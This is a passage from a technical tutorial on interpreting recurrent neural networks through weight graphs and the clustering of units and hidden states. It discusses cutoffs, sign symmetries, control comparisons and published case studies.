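After any scaling and the cutoff, software draws the remaining connections. Most layout programs place connected units close together, so a unit's position depends on the program as well as on the weights. Too many edges also make the graph hard to read. Even the strongest 1 per cent of connections in a 650-by-650 matrix gives 4,225 edges, which make a dense tangle.

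### Scaling by the sender's activity

What unit $j$ receives from unit $k$ is the weight times the sender's activity, $U_{jk}h_k$. A large weight from a nearly silent unit delivers little. Suppose three units send to the same receiver:

| Sending unit | Weight | Typical activity | Weight × activity | Kept at a weight cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | no |
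| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | no |

B and C together deliver 0.48, more than ten times as much as A, yet the graph shows A as the receiver's only input. The remedy is to multiply each column of the matrix by a typical size $s_k$ of the sender's activity before applying the cutoff:

$$e_{jk} = U_{jk}\, s_k$$

A cutoff of 0.1 on $e$ keeps B and C in the graph and drops A. In an LSTM, $s_k$ should come from the hidden state $h$, because other units do not receive the cell state.

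There are several reasonable choices of $s_k$. Lakretz and colleagues used each sender's maximum activity on their test sentences, and report that the scaling did not change their conclusions. A maximum scales a unit that is active once in a thousand words as if it were always that active. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* instead scaled the weights from units to output words by each unit's mean activity one step before the verb. After this scaling, only the first four of the ten units that ranked highest in the ablation test of one Italian network had clearly separate weights to singular and plural verbs, in line with the ablation results.

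Scaling each weight by the mean activity of the unit it comes from can also mislead. If the unit's positive and negative values cancel out, the mean is zero and all the unit's outgoing edges disappear from the graph. Scaling by the mean absolute value avoids this, but it can still keep edges from a unit whose activity never changes. For example, a unit that is always at 0.8 adds 0.24 at every step through a weight of 0.3, which has the same effect as a larger bias. If the graph is meant to show where information flows, the standard deviation of the activity is a better choice because it is zero for a constant unit.

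All these measures depend on the text used to record the activity, so a scaled graph describes the network only as it processes that text. Even then, the graph averages over connectivity that changes from step to step (discussed in a later section).

### Choosing the cutoff

A cutoff can be a fixed value, a percentile, or a number of standard deviations from the mean weight (a z-score). The table shows what each rule keeps from a 650-unit matrix of random weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped), uniform (all values within a range equally likely), or Laplace (long-tailed) distribution.

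| Rule | Gaussian | Uniform | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value above 0.2 | 19,200 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Strongest 5 per cent | 21,125 | 21,125 | 21,125 |
| More than 3 standard deviations from the mean | 1,140 | 0 | 6,070 |

A percentile rule keeps the same number of edges from any network, trained or random, so only the arrangement of the edges can be a finding. Under the other two rules, the number of edges varies with the shape and spread of the weight distribution, but it still doesn't depend on how the edges are arranged.

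A cutoff measured in standard deviations can complicate comparisons with untrained networks. Initial weights are often drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, as Dräger did for some of the networks in the ablation study described earlier. No weight in a uniform distribution is more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, so a cutoff of 3 leaves the graph with no edges. Training can then lengthen the tails of the distribution. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) found that training recurrent networks to produce stable patterns of activity raised the median absolute weight and gave the distribution a long tail. If a graph goes from no edges to thousands during training, longer tails may be the only reason.

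Z-scores help in judging a single outlying weight. If the 650 recurrent weights into one gate were Gaussian noise, about 1.8 of them on average would fall more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. A z-score of 3.2 is therefore weak evidence of a real connection if the researcher found it by searching the weights, and stronger evidence if they had chosen that pair of units beforehand.

No weight cutoff is correct in general. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) looks for small recurring patterns in the wiring of trained feed-forward networks, and acknowledges that its settings, including the weight threshold, often came from rules of thumb.

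Any cutoff also leaves out a great deal. In a Gaussian matrix, the strongest 5 per cent of weights account for about 28 per cent of the sum of squared weights, so a graph of only those weights omits the other 72 per cent. Suppose a unit receives one weight of 0.5 and 600 weights of 0.02, from senders that are each independently +1 or −1. Together, the 600 small weights typically add or subtract about $0.02 \times \sqrt{600} = 0.49$, nearly as much as the large weight, but the graph would show only the large one.

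In some networks the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) studied recurrent networks whose activation function is homogeneous, such as the rectifier, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Halving all the weights into such a unit and doubling all the weights out of it does not change what the network computes. But it can change the graph. If an incoming weight of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.2 both become 0.4, a graph with a cutoff of 0.5 loses the incoming edge. Activity scaling corrects for the change in the outgoing weights but not in the incoming ones. Tanh networks cannot be rescaled this way, because halving the input to tanh does not exactly halve its output.

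### Hubs, paths and triangles

A unit's degree is its number of edges, and a hub is a unit with an unusually high degree. In a directed graph, a hub may have many outgoing edges, many incoming edges or both. A top-5-per-cent graph of a 650-unit matrix has an average of 32.5 outgoing and 32.5 incoming edges per unit. If the weights are random, the incoming counts have a standard deviation of about 5.6, and the largest of the 650 is likely to be around 50. A unit with 50 incoming edges is therefore not evidence of special organisation, even though it would stand out in a picture.

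Shakiba and colleagues used assortativity, a correlation between the degrees of linked units, to measure whether hubs link to other hubs. They trained eleven kinds of network on three decision tasks, some starting from weights based on recordings from mouse visual cortex. In one kind, hubs tended to link to one another, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. The correlation was negative in the versions that had the same spatial constraints but started from the recorded activity. Networks can evidently learn the same tasks with different arrangements of hubs, and Shakiba and colleagues report that the differences in wiring did not simply match the differences in performance.

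A path is a chain of edges, and within a single recurrent layer each edge takes one time step. In a random graph of 650 units that keeps the strongest 5 per cent of connections, the expected number of two-step paths from one given unit to another is $648 \times 0.05^2 = 1.62$, so about 80 per cent of pairs have at least one. If the graph keeps only the strongest 1 per cent, about 6 per cent of pairs do. A path from a "subject" unit to a "verb" unit is therefore weak evidence on its own, especially when the graph keeps many connections.

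A path may also transmit very little. In a plain tanh network, a small change passing along a two-step path is multiplied by the two weights and by the slope of tanh at the middle unit, which is $1-h^2$, where $h$ is that unit's activation. With weights of 0.8 and 0.7 and a middle activation of zero, a change of 0.1 in the first unit changes the input to the final unit by 0.056. If the middle activation is 0.95, the input changes by about 0.005.

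Three units with an edge between each pair form a triangle. If the edges form a loop, from A to B to C and back to A, a small push to A returns three steps later, in the same direction if the product of the three edges' signs is positive and reversed if it is negative. If A instead acts on C both directly and through B, a positive product means that the two routes push C in the same direction.

*Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review, sets out the theory behind such products. If every cycle in a signed network has a positive product, the units divide into at most two groups, with positive links inside each group and negative links between them. (Balance energy, which comes up in a later section, is a related measure.)

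If the weights among 650 units are random, the graph of the strongest 5 per cent of connections contains about 45,600 triangles, of which about 11,400 are loops. If positive and negative edges are equally common and independently placed, half the triangles have a positive product. If 80 per cent of the edges are positive, the share rises to $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.608$. A network with 61 per cent positive triangles may therefore have no structure beyond a surplus of positive weights.

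### Reversing a unit's sign

The colour of a single edge is less informative than it seems, because tanh is an odd function: $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) notes that in a feed-forward network, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together does not change the output. The same holds in a plain recurrent network whose initial state is zero.

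Suppose unit A sends to B with a weight of 0.6, B sends to C with −0.5, and C sends to A with 0.4. B has a bias of 0.1 and A is at 0.5. Ignoring other inputs, B's value is $\tanh(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.380$, and C receives $-0.5 \times 0.380 = -0.190$. Now reverse B:

| | Original | B reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from A to B | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Bias of B | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Value of B | 0.380 | −0.380 |
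| Weight from B to C | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input to C | −0.190 | −0.190 |
| Weight from C to A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product of the three weights | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Two edges have changed colour, but C's input and the product are unchanged. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025) explains that the two sign changes cancel in every cycle through a unit, because the cycle uses two of the unit's edges. A weight from a unit to itself changes sign twice, so it stays the same.

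Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that, outside special cases, the relation between inputs and outputs determines all the weights of a recurrent network with no biases and an odd activation function of this kind, except for the order of the units and the sign of each. A network of 20 units still has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible choices of sign. Before comparing the colours of two graphs, a researcher should fix the signs by some rule, such as reversing every unit whose average activity is negative.

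In gated networks, the sign of a triangle can also be arbitrary. Reversing an LSTM unit means reversing the weights and bias that produce its candidate value, along with every weight through which its hidden state acts on anything else. The weights from other units into its gates stay the same, because a gate has no sign to reverse. In a graph of $U_g$, both of the unit's edges in a triangle change sign, as in a plain network, but in a graph of $U_i$, $U_f$ or $U_o$, only its outgoing edges change sign. Reversing one unit of a three-unit loop in these gate graphs therefore changes the sign of one edge, which changes the triangle's sign but not the network's output. The same is true of the two gate matrices of a GRU. Counts of positive and negative triangles in a gate matrix are meaningless until the researcher has chosen a sign for each unit.

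Lakretz and colleagues' two number units inhibit each other through positive weights, so the colours in the graph don't match the effect. Reversing the sign of both units would make those weights negative, and the colours would then match.

Even when the signs of the weights are reliable, small wiring patterns may not predict behaviour. *Analysis of structure and dynamics in three-neuron motifs* (Krauss, Zankl and colleagues, 2018) compared all 3,411 distinct ways to wire three units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, including weights from a unit to itself. Each unit was either 0 or 1 and switched at random with a probability that depended on its input. Differences in wiring were only very weakly related to differences in how the units behaved over time, but the ratio of positive to negative weights mattered a great deal. That ratio is not a reliable guide in a tanh network, because reversing one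 unit's sign can turn a triangle of three positive edges into one with a single positive edge.

### Graphs of two ways to solve one task

In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) used weight graphs to compare GRU networks that had learned the same task in different ways. The networks had to apply lookup tables, each of which turns one three-digit binary string into another. If table 1 turns 001 into 010 and table 2 turns 010 into 110, applying both to 001 gives 110. The hardest test used pairs of tables that had not occurred together in training.

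Five networks received ordinary training, and five more of the same design also received guidance on which input symbol to attend to at each step. The ordinary networks got at most 6 per cent of the new pairs right, while the guided ones got between 69 and 97 per cent, so the guided networks apparently learned to treat each table as a separate operation.

Baan and colleagues graphed only the weights with magnitudes above 0.2 in the encoder, which reads the input, and above 0.17 in the decoder, which produces the output. Averaged across the two kinds of network, these were about the strongest 1 per cent. One per cent of a recurrent matrix in a 512-unit layer is about 2,600 weights. The ordinary networks' graphs looked cluttered. In the guided networks, a few units had many strong connections, mostly of the same sign, which Baan and colleagues took as a sign of specialisation. They checked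 all their findings about the weights across the five runs of each kind of network.

Using the same cutoff for both kinds of network weakens the comparison, because one may have had more edges than the other, which could explain some of the clutter. A separate percentile cutoff for each network would have ruled this out. Baan and colleagues also point out that they did not scale the weights by the sending unit's activity.

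The signs of the weights also need careful interpretation. In the encoder, the strongly connected units were receivers, whose update gates took in many weights of one sign. Reversing the signs of half the senders would give these gates a mix of positive and negative weights without changing what the network does. Units with mostly positive weights in the update-gate matrix also tended to have mostly negative weights in the reset-gate matrix, and vice versa. This pattern is more robust, because reversing a sender flips its weights to both gates and so keeps their signs opposed.

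They then tested whether strongly connected units matter. First they trained a linear classifier to identify the current table from the encoder's hidden state, and added units in order of their weight in the classifier until it reached 95 per cent of its full accuracy. The ordinary networks needed 35 units on average, and the guided networks needed two. Of the units selected in the guided networks, 93 per cent were among the 5 per cent with the strongest connections, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. This links strong connections to decodable information, but does not yet show that the network uses that information.

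Next, Baan and colleagues removed all but the most strongly connected 5 per cent of units, leaving 26 in the encoder and 26 in the decoder. Accuracy on the new pairs fell from 82.3 to 12.4 per cent. After 20 further rounds of training it rose to 92.5 per cent, higher than before the removal. The drop shows that the trained network depended on the weakly connected units, although Baan and colleagues concluded that these units do not play a crucial role. The recovery shows that 52 units are enough if the network can adjust its weights. It is uncertain whether these 52 were special, because Baan and colleagues did not compare them with 52 units chosen at random. They may have been, since earlier work that the paper cites found that networks with fewer parameters could not learn the task from scratch.

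A further experiment suggests that the difference between the graphs may not explain the difference in behaviour. Baan and colleagues put parts of ordinary networks into guided ones, froze them, and retrained the rest with guidance. With a whole ordinary encoder, accuracy on the new pairs was 17 per cent. With only the encoder's recurrent weights replaced, it was 79 per cent, close to the original 82, and with only the decoder's replaced, it was 91 per cent. If this swap included the update-gate weights, as the description suggests, a guided network can work well with the recurrent weights shown in the cluttered graph.

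### A graph with one sender

A much smaller network gives a clearer result. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained plain tanh networks with 20 units to recognise simple formal languages and to add numbers. During training, an L1 penalty and random noise simplified the networks. The penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. The noise, which was proportional to each unit's previous activity, pushed the active units towards +1 or −1, where tanh is almost flat and noise has little effect.

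In the addition task, the network read two numbers in base 4, one pair of digits at a time, starting with the least significant. Given 2 and 3, it had to output 1 and carry 1, because five is written 11 in base 4. It reached 100 per cent accuracy with only six active units. All six received input weights, but in the plot of the recurrent matrix only unit 14 had visible weights back onto the layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that unit 14 presumably stores the carry, the only information the task requires from one step to the next.

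The missing edges make this argument strong. In a plain recurrent network, information passes from one step to the next only through the recurrent weights. If only unit 14 has any, its value is the network's entire memory, and a network that adds correctly must use it to store the carry. The carry is always 0 or 1, which suits a unit with two stable values.

The same reasoning fails for most weight-threshold graphs, where a missing edge only means that the weight was below the cutoff. Here, training had pushed the other weights close to zero, so almost any cutoff would give the same graph. These weights were not exactly zero, however, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not report setting them to zero, a test that would have shown whether they matter.

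### Checking a graph

Drawing the graph at several cutoffs, such as the strongest 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of weights, takes seconds. A pattern that appears at only one cutoff probably depends on the choice of cutoff. For example, a unit with 30 outgoing weights just above the 1 per cent cutoff is a prominent hub at 1 per cent but loses all 30 edges at 0.5 per cent.

Comparing the graph with one from the same network before training shows which features training produced. The threshold for both graphs should be a percentile, because a fixed value or a z-score may leave the untrained graph empty. Training also changes the distribution of weights, so a second comparison should keep that distribution and change only where the weights are in the matrix. The usual method is to shuffle the trained weights many times and recompute the measure after each shuffle.

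The two comparisons can give different results. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured how well feed-forward networks divide into groups of strongly connected units, which the next section covers. It compared each network with its untrained state and with 50 shuffled copies. In one set of experiments, penalties on the size of the weights made the networks easier to divide before pruning, but less easy to divide relative to their shuffled copies. Some of the apparent structure therefore came from the mix of large and small weights rather than from their placement. Fifty shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.02, so a search through many units or patterns needs more shuffles.

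A shuffled control should preserve the properties of the graph that the claim is not about. Shuffling the whole weight matrix destroys hubs, so it is a suitable test for hubs but a poor one for triangles, because hubs alone create extra triangles. A fairer test for triangles shuffles only the signs and leaves the edges in place. It shows whether positive triangles are more common than expected from the wiring and the overall share of positive weights.

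Repeating the analysis on several networks trained from different starting points is also worthwhile. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) found that task complexity affects variation in activity and variation in weights in opposite directions, so networks can have more similar activity over time but less similar weights. A feature in one network's graph may be one of many ways to produce the same behaviour.

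To show that the network uses the edges, which none of these checks does, the researcher has to set their weights to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Setting all the other edges to zero instead shows whether the graph is sufficient. Zeroing an edge can be as misleading as zeroing a unit, so it is better to replace the edge's contribution with its average by adding that average to the receiving unit's bias.

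The connections removed for comparison should match the strongest ones in total weight as well as in number. In a Gaussian matrix, removing the strongest 1 per cent of weights takes away on average about 3.6 times as much weight as removing the same number at random. Dräger's study of plain recurrent networks shows why this matters, although it removed couplings between patterns of activity rather than between single units. In networks that generate sine waves, removing one group of couplings raised the error by 2.08 and removing another raised it by 1.73, but the second group did more harm relative to the weight removed (21.1 against 12.3).

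Dräger also did not retrain the input and output weights after each removal. Retraining would instead test whether the damaged network still has what it needs to do the task in another way. For the guided networks of Baan and colleagues, the results with and without retraining differed by 80 percentage points.

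## Groups of units and their centroids

Even a sparse graph of 650 units is hard to take in, so researchers often sort the units into groups and describe the groups instead. They also use the same algorithms to group moments of processing, and the two analyses are easy to confuse because both start from the same table. Suppose a network with $n$ units reads a text of $T$ words, and a researcher records each unit's value at each word in a table with one row per unit and one column per word. Clustering units compares the rows to find units that behave alike, such as units that respond to prepositions. Clustering states compares the columns, each of which is the whole hidden state at one word, to find moments when the network was in a similar condition. In a network that reads binary strings, for example, a cluster of states might contain every moment at which the network has read an odd number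 of 1s.

### The k-means algorithm

The usual algorithm, k-means, works on any list of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. It picks $k$ starting centroids, often by choosing $k$ of the vectors at random.
2. It assigns each vector to the nearest centroid.
3. It moves each centroid to the average of the vectors in its cluster:

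$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i \in C_c} v_i$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Here $C_c$ is the set of vectors in cluster $c$, and $|C_c|$ is the number of vectors in it. No round can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a clustering that does not minimize this distance.

A centroid's meaning depends on which vectors are averaged. If the vectors are hidden states, the centroid has one number per unit and is itself a hidden state that the network could be in or near. If the vectors are rows of the table, the centroid has one number per word and describes the activity of an imaginary average unit, while the real units keep their own weights. Researchers can also describe each unit by its responses to particular words, its connections or a fixed embedding (as in the next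 section's method), and the centroid is then the average of those descriptions.

### Two units that mirror each other

Averaging can hide exactly what a group of units has in common. Take three units over four steps:

| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A and B carry the same information, since each one's value determines the other's. C is nearly silent and unrelated to both. Yet the squared distance between A and B is $4 \times 1.6^2 = 10.24$, while the squared distance from C to each of them is only 2.60. With $k = 2$ and starting centroids chosen from the three units, k-means always separates A from B and puts C with one of them. Both results have the same total squared distance to the centroids, 1.30, so the starting point or an arbitrary tie-break decides which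 one k-means returns. Grouping A with B would give a total of 5.12 and a centroid of zero at every step, as if the units were silent, although both are strongly active.

Clustering the columns of the same table, which are hidden states, avoids this problem. Steps 1 and 2 form one cluster, with centroid (0.8, −0.8, 0), and steps 3 and 4 form another, with centroid (−0.8, 0.8, 0). As the previous section explained, reversing a unit's sign can leave a network's output unchanged. It also leaves the distance between any two hidden states unchanged, but it changes the distances between units. Clusters of units, unlike clusters of states, can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of signs.

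### Scaling, the number of clusters and random starts

Researchers often rescale each unit's activity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before clustering. The squared distance between two units then depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2T(1 - \rho)$$

Identical units are at distance 0, unrelated units at $2T$ and mirrored units at $4T$, the largest possible value, so rescaling does not bring A and B together. Basing the distance on $|\rho|$ does, but it requires an algorithm that accepts any table of distances, which rules out k-means. Another drawback of rescaling is that the small fluctuations of a unit like C count as much as the large swings of A.

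Scaling matters for states too, especially for an LSTM's unbounded cell state. Suppose one unit counts from 0 to 10 while another stores grammatical number as 0.8 or −0.8. A difference of 3 in the count adds 9 to the squared distance between two moments, while a difference in grammatical number adds only 2.56, so k-means will mostly group moments by count. If each unit's values are equally common and the researcher rescales both units to a standard deviation of 1, the same differences add 0.9 and 4, so grammatical number has the larger effect.

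The total squared distance cannot be used to choose $k$, because the best achievable total falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. A common alternative is the silhouette score. For each vector $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

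is close to 1 for a well-placed vector and negative for one that would fit better elsewhere. The researcher picks the $k$ with the highest average. Since the score needs at least two clusters, it can never show that there are no groups at all.

The effect of the random start also needs checking. The standard precaution is to run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest total. It also helps to compare the other good results with it, because if quite different groups give nearly equal totals, as with A, B and C, the groups provide little information about the network. Comparing separately trained networks is a stricter test. Since unit numbers do not correspond between networks, clusters have to be matched by their centroids or functions rather than their members.

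### Units that respond to the same words

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, grouped units by the words that change them. Their tool, RNNVis, estimates the expected response of unit $j$ to word $w$ by averaging how much the unit's value changes whenever the network reads that word:

$$\hat{s}_j(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} (h_{t,j} - h_{t-1,j})$$

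where $N_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. For LSTMs, they used the cell state $c$ in place of $h$. They then treated units and words as two kinds of node in one graph, linked by these responses, and clustered both together. This method, spectral co-clustering, pairs each group of units with a group of words, which can serve as its label.

They tried this with ten clusters on the upper layer of an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on newspaper text. One group of words contained the prepositions "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained the modal verbs "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. The prepositions were strongly linked to two groups of units, so the one-to-one pairing is only approximate.

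In the same LSTM, units 48 and 123 mirrored each other, responding to verbs such as "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs. RNNVis sets the strength of the link between a group of units and a group of words to the average response over all unit-word pairs. If units 48 and 123 were in one group, their responses to these verbs would tend to cancel. Another view in the tool, which follows a sentence word by word, avoids this by adding up each group's positive and negative values separately.

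Mirroring may also explain their second example, a GRU with 50 units that classified restaurant reviews. One of the experts using the tool asked for two clusters, expecting one for positive and one for negative sentiment, and the words divided that way. But Ming and colleagues note that the units use positive and negative values for opposite sentiments. In a retrained version of the network, the units that responded negatively to "worst" responded positively to "excellent". The two groups of units may therefore encode the same sentiment signal with opposite signs, rather than one group encoding praise and the other complaints.

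The groups were still useful. Words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the first GRU's negative group, which led the researchers to discover that the data had about three times as many positive reviews as negative ones. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. However, a group based on responses shows only which words change its units, not whether the network needs those units.

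### Units that are busy in the same tasks

Neuroscientists have combined grouping with removal in networks that perform many tasks. They measure a unit's task variance, which is how much its activity varies across the different stimuli of one task, with random noise switched off. Dividing a unit's task variances by the largest one gives a profile with one number per task, and k-means then groups units with similar profiles. This method does put mirrored units in the same group, because $h$ and $-h$ have the same variance. The centroid is the group's average profile, which shows how strongly a typical member takes part in each task. Members can still carry different information, since two units that respond most to opposite stimuli can have the same profile.

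The first networks analysed this way had 256 units and learned 20 tasks based on animal experiments. The researchers lesioned each cluster by setting its outgoing weights to zero, then measured performance on every task. One cluster was specialised for tasks that require a response in the direction opposite the stimulus, and two others were each specialised for decisions based on a different input channel. The choice of activation function strongly affected the number of clusters. More than 80 per cent of networks with softplus or rectifier units, whose activity has no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had two, the minimum the procedure allowed, so some of these may have had no real groups. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a benchmark of working memory, applied the same measure to its own networks and chose eight clusters,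 the number with the highest silhouette score.

Lesions also suggest that a cluster can represent a step that several tasks share rather than a whole task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, lesioning one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. The lesion changed how the network's state moved during the response period but not while the stimulus was present.

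*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* lesions clusters and also tests whether a single cluster is sufficient, by keeping only that cluster's outgoing weights. Its networks had 256 units that communicated through brief pulses. A cluster's importance could differ considerably between two versions of the same task that used different input channels.

### When the groups are not made of units

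A layer can perform two tasks separately even if no division of its units shows this. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of these tasks. They compared a task that requires responding away from a stimulus (task A) with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli (task B). For each unit $j$ they computed the fractional task variance

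$$\text{FTV}_j(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_j(A) - \text{TV}_j(B)}{\text{TV}_j(A) + \text{TV}_j(B)}$$

where $\text{TV}_j$ is the unit's task variance. A unit with variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8, so it works mostly on task A. By this measure, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the two tasks in the softplus network, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network.

They then looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the layer harms only task A and removing another part harms only task B. The table gives their score for how clearly each division achieved this:

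| Division of the layer | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units assigned by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A subspace is a set of directions in the layer's activity, and each direction can involve every unit. Suppose one unit's value is $a + b$ and another's is $a - b$, where task A needs only $a$ and task B needs only $b$. Removing either unit harms both tasks, so no clustering of units could separate the tasks, but removing the average of the two units, which is $a$, harms only task A.

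Rotations give an optimiser more freedom than assigning whole units does, and Saha and colleagues trained each subspace to be sufficient for its task, so a higher score for subspaces is less surprising than it looks. But they measured the effects of ablation on held-out data, and an optimised assignment of units still scored only 0.08 in the tanh network. Poor clustering therefore does not seem to explain the lack of unit groups there.

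### Grouping units by their connections

Researchers can also group units by their weights. A good division puts most of the strong connections inside the groups. Filan and colleagues measured this with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total absolute weight between group $X_i$ and all other units. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the absolute weights attached to each unit in the group, so connections inside the group count twice. Each term is thus the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it.

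Suppose four units form a chain with connection weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Cutting the chain in the middle gives $0.1/1.9 + 0.1/1.7 = 0.11$. Grouping the first unit with the third and the second with the fourth gives 2, the highest possible value for two groups, because every connection then runs between the groups.

Finding the best division is impractical in a large network, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which approximates it. The algorithm computes $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the weights, gives each unit one coordinate from each eigenvector, and runs k-means on these coordinates. Each centroid is the average of the coordinates in its group and does not describe the units' activity. Since the graph uses absolute weights, reversing a unit's sign does not change the groups.

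They divided their networks into 12 groups. Before training, perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86 per cent of an average group's connection weight led outside it. Results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups but not with 2. The researchers retrained networks whose n-cuts were close to zero only because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest. They raised the number of random starts for k-means from 10 to 100 for large image classifiers, where the clusters were less stable. These classifiers were reliably easier to divide than 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights.

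The task also made a difference. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class. In the other, they were unrelated and the network had to add their class numbers, so it could usefully process the two halves separately. Relative to shuffled copies, the networks trained on unrelated images were easier to divide.

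All these networks were feed-forward, so the results do not show that recurrent layers form groups. The four recurrent matrices of an LSTM might also divide differently from one another.

### Whether activity and weights give the same groups

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, made recurrent networks form groups and then compared activity with weights. They divided each layer into two equal halves in advance and penalised the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one half's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. The full training loss was

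$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_I \hat{I}$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ is an L2 penalty on the weights and $\hat{I}$ is the mutual information, estimated by a second network. The two networks trained in alternation, one improving the estimate and the other trying to lower it.

A plain recurrent network of 40 units, with activity that fades gradually, had to remember two independent bits. A GRU had to separate two chaotic signals that the researchers had added together. To measure how well each network divided, they used modularity:

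$$Q = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2M}\right)\delta(s_i, s_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of unit $i$'s links, and $M$ is the total strength of all links. The factor $\delta(s_i, s_j)$ is 1 if both units are in the same half and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is zero if the halves have no more internal links than chance would produce, and it cannot exceed 0.5 when the two halves are equally connected. Link strengths were absolute correlations for activity, so mirrored units counted as similar, and absolute recurrent weights for connections.

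With the mutual-information penalty, average modularity in the memory task was 0.299 for activity and 0.114 for weights. In the GRU, it was 0.375 for activity and 0.088 for weights. Without the penalty, both GRU and memory networks lost their grouping. Activity modularity in the memory task was −0.016, and weight modularity in the GRU was −0.005. All 20 memory networks learned the task with or without the penalty.

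Tomoda and colleagues also used an algorithm to find groups in the GRU's correlations without giving it the intended halves. They compared its groups with the halves using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.926 with the penalty and 0.018 without it. With the penalty, the groups found from activity matched the halves almost perfectly, but the weights reflected the halves only weakly. In the GRU, this may be partly because the weight figure covers only the candidate-state matrix, although the two gate matrices also connect units.

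In 10 of the 20 memory networks, the weights showed no clear division. In the example examined, half of the network was almost silent and the other half stored both bits. Two groups share little information if one contains mostly noise, so low mutual information does not guarantee a useful division of labour.

The L2 penalty helped groups in activity become groups in weights. Without it, the GRU's weight modularity fell to 0.013, while its activity modularity stayed at 0.380. Activity also divided earlier in training than the weights did. The researchers suggest that specialisation in activity drives the reorganisation of weights, but the training loss favours this order, because it penalises shared activity directly and does not specifically discourage connections between the halves.

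### From clusters of states to an automaton

Clusters of states summarise a network's activity, and if they are tight enough, we can also use them to replace the network with a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed list of states, an output for each state (such as "accept" or "reject"), and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández extracted automata from the tanh networks whose weight graph the previous section described. Noise during training had pushed the active units close to +1 or −1, so each pattern of signs was a cluster, and nobody had to choose $k$. One network learned to recognise strings of a's and b's in which an odd run of b's never follows an odd run of a's. Its four active units allowed 16 patterns, but only eight occurred.

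To build the table, the researchers started the network at points in one cluster, fed it a symbol, and recorded where it went. For a given symbol, every point in a cluster led to the same next cluster. They then merged states that gave the same result for every future input. Three of the eight states were equivalent, since all three accept the string and lead to equivalent states for every symbol. Two others were permanent "reject" states. Merging each group left five states, the smallest automaton for the language.

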